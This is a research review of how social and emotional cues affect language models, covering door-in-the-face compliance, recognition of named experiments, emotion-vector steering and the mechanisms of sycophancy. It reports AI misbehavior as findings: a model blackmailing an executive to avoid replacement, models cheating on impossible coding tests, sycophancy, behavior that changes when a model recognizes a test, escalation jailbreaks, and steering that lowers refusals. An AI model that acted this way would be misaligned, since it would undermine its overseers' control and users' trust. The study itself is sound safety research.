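P′ = kP / (1 + (k − 1)P)

If a social cue multiplies an answer's odds by 20, an answer that starts at 5% rises to 51%, while one that starts at 0.05% rises only to 1%. Answers close to the model's own usually start with more probability than distant ones, so the same cue can make the model look open to nearby opinions but not to distant ones.

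This would also explain why the pattern mostly disappeared when Wang and Koch tested four models on 17 factual questions. A model that is confident in a factual answer gives almost no probability to any other answer, near or far, so multiplying that probability has little effect. Qwen-3.7-Max didn't move toward the suggested answer at any distance. Wang and Koch conclude that the effect of distance is specific to moral judgment. Their main analysis adjusts for the model's confidence in its own answer, but separating the two explanations requires comparing near and far answers that started with the same probability.

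### After a yes and after a no

The foot-in-the-door technique starts with a request so small that most people grant it. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser telephoned women in California and asked a few questions about household products. A few days later, they asked whether several men could come to the house for two hours and list everything in the cupboards. Of the women who had answered the first questions, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of women who received only the large request.

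Models respond strongly to similar sequences of requests. Jordan cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which gradual escalation from harmless to harmful requests succeeded in 84% to 94% of attempts on average. But each answer adds another example of the model helping, so the result would be the same whether the model was continuing that pattern or acting on a humanlike desire for consistency.

The door-in-the-face technique is more informative because it starts with a refusal. In 1975, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with 16.7% of students who had received only the zoo request. A direct replication in 2021 found the same effect, although reviews of many studies put the average effect at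 a correlation of only about 0.07 to 0.15.

If a model simply continues the pattern in its context, the opposite should happen, because that context now contains an assistant refusing. Jordan's August 2026 experiment tested this prediction on nine models, using requests for opinions about institutions. The large request demanded a supposedly objective ranking and a statement that anyone who disagreed was a fool or brainwashed. The models declined it in 82% to 100% of conversations. A reply to the small request counted as compliance only if two models from other companies, which did not see the earlier conversation, agreed that it complied.

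As the results for persuasion and refusals showed, the technique raised compliance in four of Anthropic's models, including Opus 5, and lowered it in three other models. Compliance rose from 6.5% to 32.3% in Opus 4.5, from 20.3% to 37.0% in Sonnet 5 and from 3.7% to 17.3% in Opus 4.8. Capability alone doesn't explain the difference, since compliance rose less in Opus 4.8 than in the older Opus 4.5, and it fell in GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

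Jordan's control, in which the model first refuses a large request about an unrelated topic, makes it possible to divide the total effect into two parts. The first is the effect of having refused something. The second is the additional effect of retreating from a larger version of the same request. Jordan reports enough figures to calculate both for three models:

| Model | Effect of an unrelated refusal | Additional effect of the retreat | Total |
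|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +16.8 | +19.7 | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +10.7 | +15.1 | +25.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −30.5 | +14.5 | −16.0 |

The retreat helped about as much with Haiku as with the two Opus models. Haiku and the Opus models responded differently to an earlier refusal, and only Haiku responded as simple continuation predicts. The retreat had a significant additional effect in seven of the nine models, but the effect was not always large. Gemini 3.1 Pro granted the small request in only 1.7% of conversations after refusing the large one, so the retreat can have added at most 1.7 percentage points.

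One explanation for the effect in humans is that people feel they should return a concession. Jordan suggests instead that the models were staying consistent with what they had said when they refused. A model that declines to publish an "objective" ranking can still give an opinion without contradicting itself, but one that declines to write harmful instructions has also ruled out a shorter version. This would explain why the technique helped with the opinion questions but not with the public test requests, most of which were for something the user could use.

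In a further test on six models, compliance after a refusal was 20.5 points higher than with a direct request when the user wanted an opinion or explanation, but 11.7 points lower when the user wanted something usable. In a larger set of opinion and explanation requests from the public tests, the gain was only 6.4 points, and its interval included zero. The drop for usable content is therefore better established than the gain for opinions and explanations.

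The wording of a refusal may also affect whether a model grants the smaller request. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its refusals of the large request with an offer to do something else, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5. A model that has just offered to share an opinion may be more likely to give one when asked. The smaller request did succeed more often after refusals that offered something covering it, but this association disappeared after Jordan accounted for the type of request and whether the model had really refused the large one. Jordan proposes testing the effect of the offer by inserting the same refusal with and without it.

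The compliance gains in Anthropic's models rule out the idea that one refusal always makes another more likely. The gains could still come from a context effect that depends on the refusal's content, and they don't establish that the models learned a human pattern. In people, the door-in-the-face technique works best when the request serves a good cause, and it can backfire when the first request is outrageous. Jordan's small requests served no good cause and the large ones were outrageous, yet Opus 5's compliance rose slightly more than the students' did in 1975. Its compliance also rose after an unrelated refusal, whereas the original effect in people depended on the second request being a concession.

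### When a model knows which experiment it is in

If models recognize a famous experiment and act out its published result, changing the content should weaken the effect, and naming the experiment in the prompt should strengthen it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested both predictions in September 2026. Some prompts named the experiment, and others called it a routine task. Some used the textbook version, and others used invented material with the same structure, such as matching strings of symbols instead of lines.

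Bose ran the test of conformity on three open models and the others only on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. These are the results for gpt-oss-120B:

| Effect | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.39 | about 0.37 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 | about 0.50 |
| Anchoring | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
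| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | about 0.35 |

Conformity is how often the model gives the group's answer when the whole group is wrong. Framing is how much more often the model prefers a safe option when the prompt describes outcomes as gains instead of losses. Anchoring is how far an estimate moves toward a number in the prompt, where 1 means all the way. Sunk cost is how much more often the model chooses to continue a failing project when the prompt mentions money already spent.

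The conformity result fits recognition of the experiment best. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group unless the prompt included the experiment's name. When the name was included, the model often stated the right answer and then gave the group's, explaining that it was following the consensus. Invented content cut the effect by about half. But the model conformed 83% of the time, whereas recall of the published figure would have produced a rate of around a third. It seems to have acted out the role of a conforming participant without reproducing how often real participants conformed.

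The name may also have worked as an instruction to conform, because "Asch conformity experiment" includes the behavior being tested. Bose proposes giving a conformity task the name of an anchoring experiment, which would help separate these explanations, but has not run this test. Naming the experiment made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.3 70B unless the prompt also described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony. With that description, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46% of textbook trials and 4% of invented ones, which is consistent with it having memorized the experiment.

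Prompts that don't name the experiment are a better test of whether a model recognizes it without being told and reproduces its known result. All three models showed zero conformity on the textbook version of the line task, even though it is famous. Either they didn't recognize the task, or they did and still answered correctly. Soffer and colleagues also didn't name the experiment and found 13.3% conformity across twelve open models, but their tests included much harder questions, on which a majority's answer can be useful evidence.

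The framing effect also appeared only when the prompt named it, but it was stronger in an invented scenario than in the textbook one. This rules out recall of the textbook scenario's exact result as the explanation. A model could still know that people in framing experiments generally avoid risk when outcomes look like gains, and apply that to a new story. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the stronger effect may have come from the particular story.

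Anchoring depended on what the model knew. It gave the answer it knew for familiar quantities and ignored the number in the prompt. It had nothing else to go on for invented quantities, so it reasonably used that number as its estimate. People's estimates fall somewhere in between, even when they have partial knowledge. Naming the experiment made almost no difference, so recognizing it can't explain the anchoring result.

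The model showed no sunk cost effect even when the prompt named the experiment, so knowing what an experiment is about isn't always enough to produce the expected result. But Bose's prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would cost less. With a vaguer description, the money already spent could have influenced the decision more easily.

Two further tests failed, and their failures also matter for studying social influence. The first tested favoritism by asking the model to divide points between members of arbitrary groups. The model refused 23.8% of the time when the prompt named the textbook experiment, but only about 2% of the time when the prompt also gave it an agreeable or disagreeable personality. Refusals therefore removed many more answers when the model had no assigned personality, so comparing the remaining answers provides little evidence about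 favoritism.

The second experiment tested reciprocity by having another participant do the model a favor before making a burdensome request. The model always complied when given an agreeable personality, with or without the favor, and almost never complied when given a disagreeable one, so the personalities hid any effect the favor might have had. When the model had no assigned personality, the favor raised compliance in some versions and lowered it in others, so the model showed no consistent tendency to return a favor.

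Other studies also suggest that models don't simply repeat published results. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* compares answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with the findings of original studies and of a large project that repeated those studies on people. Describing people as consumers lowered trust in both the original study and the replication, but not in GPT-3.5's answers. In another case, GPT-3.5's answers matched a failed replication instead of the original finding, though both results could have been in its training data.

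Recognizing a test can change a model's answers in other ways too. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* reports that the reasoning model o1 described less hazardous drinking when it could recognize an alcohol questionnaire. Its answers about mental health changed much less. The GPT-4o models' answers changed a lot on mental health, but on alcohol they changed little or moved in the opposite direction.

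Running the Putin experiment both with and without naming dissonance theory would show whether GPT-4o was acting out a familiar experiment. Replacing Putin with an invented leader would be less useful, because the essay would then be the model's only information about him. Keeping Putin and offering the choice in words that dissonance researchers don't normally use would be a better way to make the experiment less familiar.

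## What measurements inside models show

To test whether a process inside a model works like an emotion, researchers record the model's activity between prompt and reply, change part of that activity, and check whether the reply changes too. They do this because they can't tell from the replies alone.

### Finding a direction and testing it

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, which later layers use and update. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the list has 4,096 numbers. These numbers define an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space.

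To find the direction for fear, researchers run the model on many texts about frightened people and average the lists. They then subtract the average over texts about all emotions:

v = (average activity on fearful texts) − (average activity on texts about all emotions)

The subtraction removes whatever the texts have in common, such as being stories in English. The remaining vector, v, is the fear vector, and it can serve as a detector. The further the model's activity on a new text extends in the direction of v, the more strongly that text activates the fear vector.

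A detector can pick up information that the model never uses. A speedometer tracks a car's speed, but moving its needle doesn't make the car go faster. Steering tests whether the direction affects behavior, by adding the vector to the activity while the model works:

h′ = h + α · N · v / ‖v‖

h is the activity vector at one token, N is the typical length of such vectors at that layer, and α is the strength of the push. A strength of 0.05 adds 5% of the typical length. This is larger than it sounds, because a random vector in 4,096 dimensions extends only about 1/√4096, or 1.6%, of its length along any given direction.

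### Vectors for 171 emotion words

In April 2026, Anthropic applied this method to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", the researchers had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in total. The stories could not contain the emotion word or a direct synonym. In one story for "desperate", a man whose rent check has bounced takes his belongings to a pawn shop.

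The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activity from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main patterns of variation in its activity on emotionally neutral dialogues, because these had sometimes influenced the readings.

The researchers checked the vectors in several ways. In a large collection of unrelated documents, each vector responded most strongly to passages about its emotion. The "desperate" vector also made words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. In a stricter check, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more, and only the dose changes, from 1,000 to 8,000 mg. The "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, though only in later layers. Since the prompts differed only in that number, the vector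 wasn't just matching frightening words.

The vectors were also arranged roughly as psychologists often describe emotions, by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). The main axis of variation among the vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and the second axis correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Anthropic did not find this surprising, since simple models of word meaning might show the same arrangement.

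### When the vectors become active

A cue in a user's message and its effect on the reply can involve different emotion vectors, so an angry message doesn't simply put the model into an angry state. The researchers wrote prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a suitable reply, such as a cheerful plan to drive through the night without sleep. Emotion readings at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with readings just before the reply. Readings during the reply correlated more strongly with those just before it (0.87) than with those at the end of the user's message (0.59).

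Fine-tuning also changes which vectors a cue activates. Anthropic gave the base and fine-tuned versions of Sonnet 4.5 a message calling the model the wisest AI the user had ever met and "basically perfect". The fine-tuned version had lower readings for "happy" and "jubilant" and higher readings for "uneasy" and "troubled". The base version replied that it was flattered, while the fine-tuned version said such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". When a user asked how the model felt about Anthropic possibly retiring it, the fine-tuned version had a higher reading for "brooding" and a lower one for "cheerful". If other companies' training has similar effects, flattery could work on an early chatbot and fail on its successor, even though both learned from the same kind of human text.

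### What steering changed

The first steering test measured Sonnet 4.5's preferences. The model chose between the two activities in every possible pairing of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. They then repeated the test while adding an emotion vector at the tokens that described some of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would now choose an activity over a previously equal rival about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile", instead of half the time.

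These pushes had a strength of 0.5, ten times that of the pushes in the table below. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words for an activity may also work much like describing the activity as blissful. The result shows that the vector's meaning affects the model's choices, but this effect need not involve anything like a mood.

The best-known result comes from a shutdown scenario in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex reads that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In a second scenario, the model has to write code that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution can pass them all. The model can say so, or cheat with code that passes the tests without solving the general problem. The figures in the second column come from one of seven such tasks, which is to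 add up a list of numbers within an impossible time limit.

| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across all seven coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers steered it strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they steered it just as strongly toward "desperate". When they steered it away from "calm", it wrote outbursts in capitals, but when they steered it toward "desperate", it sometimes cheated while its reasoning read as composed. Researchers who look for emotional language in a reply could therefore miss a representation that is affecting it.

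The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so neither unpleasantness alone nor a push in an arbitrary direction explains why "desperate" increased it. A small push toward "angry" increased blackmail, but a larger one reduced it, partly because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and so gave up its leverage.

The blackmail figures describe an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic used it because the finished version showed so many signs of recognizing the scenario as a test that it didn't blackmail anyone. Anthropic says the released model rarely blackmails anyone. The scenario also differs from a user's threat to shut down a chatbot. Alex discovers the danger in other people's emails and has a way to prevent it, while a chatbot threatened by a user can avoid shutdown only by doing what the user asks.

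Anthropic tested sycophancy with prompts in which users made implausible claims. Steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made replies more sycophantic, and steering away from them made replies harsher. One user claimed to have painted events before they happened. Without steering, the model's reply politely explained how people notice coincidences and forget misses. When the model was steered toward "loving", its reply encouraged the user to keep painting and called the ability a "profound gift".

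Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights, but they have found similar vectors in other models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changes behavior even in a model with 124 million parameters, so such vectors evidently don't require a very capable model. Anthropic's way of extracting the vectors didn't carry over directly, though.

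### Functional and felt emotion

Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" for behavior that is modeled on that of a person with an emotion and that an internal representation of the emotion concept helps produce. Feeling an emotion would also require subjective experience, so the desperate-sounding blackmail can show a functional emotion even if the model does not feel desperate.

The researchers also found that these vectors differ from human emotion in ways beyond the lack of a body. The vectors follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a joke. The same vectors also serve the user, the assistant and characters in stories, so a high reading for "afraid" doesn't by itself indicate whose fear it is. The researchers tried to find a separate, lasting record of a speaker's emotion. Their detector worked on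 dialogues they had created for the purpose, but in ordinary documents it responded to little that was emotionally relevant. They point out that the model could look up earlier emotions in the conversation when needed, so a lasting mood may be the wrong thing to look for.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even the functional claim has only partial support. In animals, an emotion reorganizes attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Claude's vectors adjust its output without that wider change. The paper also contrasts Claude's distinct, consistent vectors with the variable patterns of brain activity in human emotions.

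Another objection is that the vectors may represent situations rather than emotions. The characters in the stories for "desperate" tend to have run out of money, time or options, so the vector averaged from those stories could represent "no options left" as much as a feeling. Anthropic acknowledges that details of the settings may have affected the vectors. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) goes further and argues that the method can't distinguish emotions from situations. If the vectors do represent situations, steering toward "desperate" makes the model continue as though the situation were hopeless, and the model behaves like a person because stories about hopeless situations describe how people behave in them. The steering results would still hold, but "emotion" would be a misleading name for their cause.

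### Arousal, agreement and refusal

Anthropic's steering experiments didn't test whether emotional sentences in users' prompts work through these vectors. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They calculated emotion vectors for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B from short texts that people had labeled with 27 emotions. They then had each model rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, and used regression to find the two directions that best matched the ratings.

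They steered along each direction and counted how often the model refused harmful requests and how often its answer to an opinion question matched the user's stated view. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Steering along the arousal direction | Refused harmful requests | Agreed with the user's political view |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 93.5% | 61% |
| None | 86.5% | 78% |
| +0.30 | 59.5% | 84% |

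Raising arousal made the model more compliant and more agreeable, while steering in random directions barely changed either rate. At a strength of +0.45, refusals fell to about 5%, but that figure is hard to interpret because 29% to 71% of replies under steering this strong were abnormal text, which isn't useful compliance. The Qwen3-14B result is easier to interpret because fewer than 1% of replies were abnormal. Its refusal rate ranged from 67% to 95.5%, though it needed much stronger steering.

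It is less certain that this direction represents arousal. Across 44,728 words, Llama's activity correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Steering toward pleasant valence also raised the text's intensity by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about as much as steering toward arousal did (0.50). Yet steering valence affected refusals less consistently, which suggests that intensity alone did not make the model comply.

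The researchers explain their results by what they call lexical mediation. In Llama, 77.1% of refusals began with "I can't", which never began a compliant reply. Compliant replies often began with "Here" or "Yes". The model's vectors for producing refusal words lie on the unpleasant, low-arousal side, and those for compliance words lie on the more pleasant side. A push toward higher arousal therefore makes the reply less likely to open with refusal words, and the rest of the reply follows from its opening, whether or not the model is in anything like an excited state.

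In one experiment, researchers selected 21 words typical of refusal or compliance and held the scores that determine how likely each word is at their initial values throughout the reply. Without steering, this cut Llama's refusals from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing the scores of 21 random words had no effect.

The test is less convincing about how steering works. Steering toward low arousal raised refusals by 3.5 points when the words were free to vary (from 86.5% to 90.0%) and by 18 points when they were frozen (from 26.0% to 44.0%). The gap between steered and unsteered replies therefore grew, although Sun, Yan and colleagues write that the steering effect collapsed. Steering may already have influenced the initial scores, in which case the freeze would have preserved part of its effect. Freezing the words at their unsteered scores while steering everything else would be a better test.

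Results for single emotions also fit this account poorly. Llama rated joy and excitement as both pleasant and intense, so adding either emotion's vector should have reduced refusals, but both raised the refusal rate, to between 90% and 96%. This may be because each single-emotion vector is the difference between emotional and neutral texts, so all of them share a component for emotional text in general. The researchers removed that component before finding the arousal direction, but an emotional prompt might well contain it.

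Finally, they measured how emotional sentences in a prompt shift the model's activity. They attribute the 15 sentences to EmotionPrompt, a 2023 method whose creators claimed it improved accuracy, but none is among that method's eleven texts. All 15 are bleak, such as "Your friend Bob is sick" and "Every bridge you had has been burned". Every one lowered both valence and arousal, and the largest shift came with a 30% increase in refusals.

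That matches the direction of the steering effect, and it is the most direct evidence so far linking emotional wording, internal activity and refusals. However, it covers only gloomy sentences, which made Llama less compliant. Only the steering results support the claim that an exciting or encouraging prompt raises compliance by raising arousal. The study also reports no comparison with a neutral sentence, such as "Your friend Bob is at work". The model may refuse a harmful request that follows news of a death because the news makes the request look more dangerous.

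### One label, different directions

The two steering studies found opposite effects on sycophancy. In Claude, steering toward "calm", a low-arousal emotion, made replies more sycophantic, while in Llama, lowering arousal made them less so. The studies used different models and also measured different behaviors as sycophancy. Anthropic scored replies to users with implausible beliefs, while Sun, Yan and colleagues counted matching answers to opinion questions.

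*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tests whether two kinds of sycophancy have the same internal representation. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a false claim and then accepts it after the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, it starts neutral and then endorses the user's view. The researchers collected 1,000 conversations for each kind from each of two models. Half of the conversations were sycophantic, and the researchers trained simple classifiers to recognize these from the model's internal activity.

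In the table, a score of 1 means that the classifier always ranks a sycophantic conversation above one that isn't, and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

A classifier trained on one kind of sycophancy, opinion or factual, recognized the other almost as well in Gemma but much worse in Llama. The steering vectors for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Llama's opinion vector could change its rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, but its factual vector could change that rate by only 19.

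This evidence also has a weakness, because the factual and opinion conversations may differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy. Baez and colleagues matched them on length, pushback phrases and several other features but expect that some differences remain. Separating factual from opinion sycophancy was still useful in practice, since steering Llama with two separate vectors reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined vector.

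Two prompts with social cues can therefore raise the same score for different internal reasons. If insistence made a model give up a correct answer and flattery made it endorse a political opinion, a single sycophancy score would count both as agreement, even though they may involve nearly unrelated internal directions, at least in Llama. Researchers therefore need to retest a mechanism found for one cue in one model before assuming it applies to another cue or model.

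### Whether a prompt works through the representation

Steering shows that changing a representation can change a model's behavior, but a prompt that produces the same behavior may do so in another way. To test whether the prompt works through the steered representation, researchers have to block that representation while the model reads the prompt and see how much of the prompt's effect disappears.

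Let Y be the rate of compliance. The share of a cue's effect that passes through a representation is then

share = [Y(cue) − Y(cue, representation reset)] / [Y(cue) − Y(control)]

Resetting a representation means returning it to its level under the control prompt while changing nothing else. On average, GPT-4o mini complied with the insult request 28% of the time with the control prompt and 67% with the cue. If a model with the same rates still complied 60% of the time after the reset, 7 of the 39 percentage points, or 18% of the effect, would depend on that representation.

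None of the studies described here has done this for an emotion vector and an emotional prompt, and perhaps no published study has. Anthropic came close when it steered the model away from "desperate" in the shutdown scenario, which reduced blackmail from 22% to zero. But subtracting a fixed amount can push a representation far below its ordinary level. To measure the threat's effect, Anthropic would have needed to set "desperate" to the level it has when the scenario includes no planned replacement.

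A blocking test also needs a control for general damage, because removing part of a model's activity can disrupt anything it does. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed eight emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 models that were labeling tweets as positive or negative. This lowered accuracy more than removing random directions with a similar effect on overall activity, by 2.4 points in one model and 1.1 points in the other. On sentences from movie reviews, the extra losses were under a point and not significant. The effects are small for a task about positive and negative feeling, although the models may have had similar information in other directions. The study didn't test whether removing emotion directions changes a model's response to an emotional cue.

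Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, tested which components inside a model affect its answer when a passage argues for a wrong one. They gave models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families four-option questions, with either a persuasive passage for a wrong answer or a neutral sentence. They recorded each component's activity with the neutral sentence, then inserted it into the run with the persuasive passage, one component at a time. Most replacements had almost no effect, but those in a few attention heads, which select earlier tokens and copy information from them, restored much of the support for the right answer.

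In Llama 3, the most important attention head copied whichever option it attended to. The persuasive passage switched its attention from the right option to the wrong one, and the researchers traced the switch to earlier heads that responded to keywords in the passage. They used logical, emotional and credibility appeals, and describe one pathway for persuasion in general. That pathway looks more like redirected copying than a change of mood. But they replaced the whole appeal with a neutral sentence, so some of the effect could come from naming the wrong answer rather than arguing for it. They also traced the pathway only on questions where persuasion had succeeded, and didn't study refusals.

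*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a user's stated opinion. Replacing the activity at a critical late layer with activity from a plain prompt reduced sycophancy, by 36% in a Llama model, and the reverse swap created it. Replacing a layer's activity removes much more than one concept, so the result shows roughly where the opinion takes effect but not whether the model represents it as social pressure, as evidence, or just as a mention of an answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier work had not identified the components that carry a stated opinion or shown whether bare pushback uses the same ones.

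*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026) found that models often shifted toward a false claim in the prompt whether or not it was presented as the user's belief, which suggests that at least part of the mechanism isn't social. An intervention on the model substantially reduced this shift and left most other abilities intact, but it also made the model less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.
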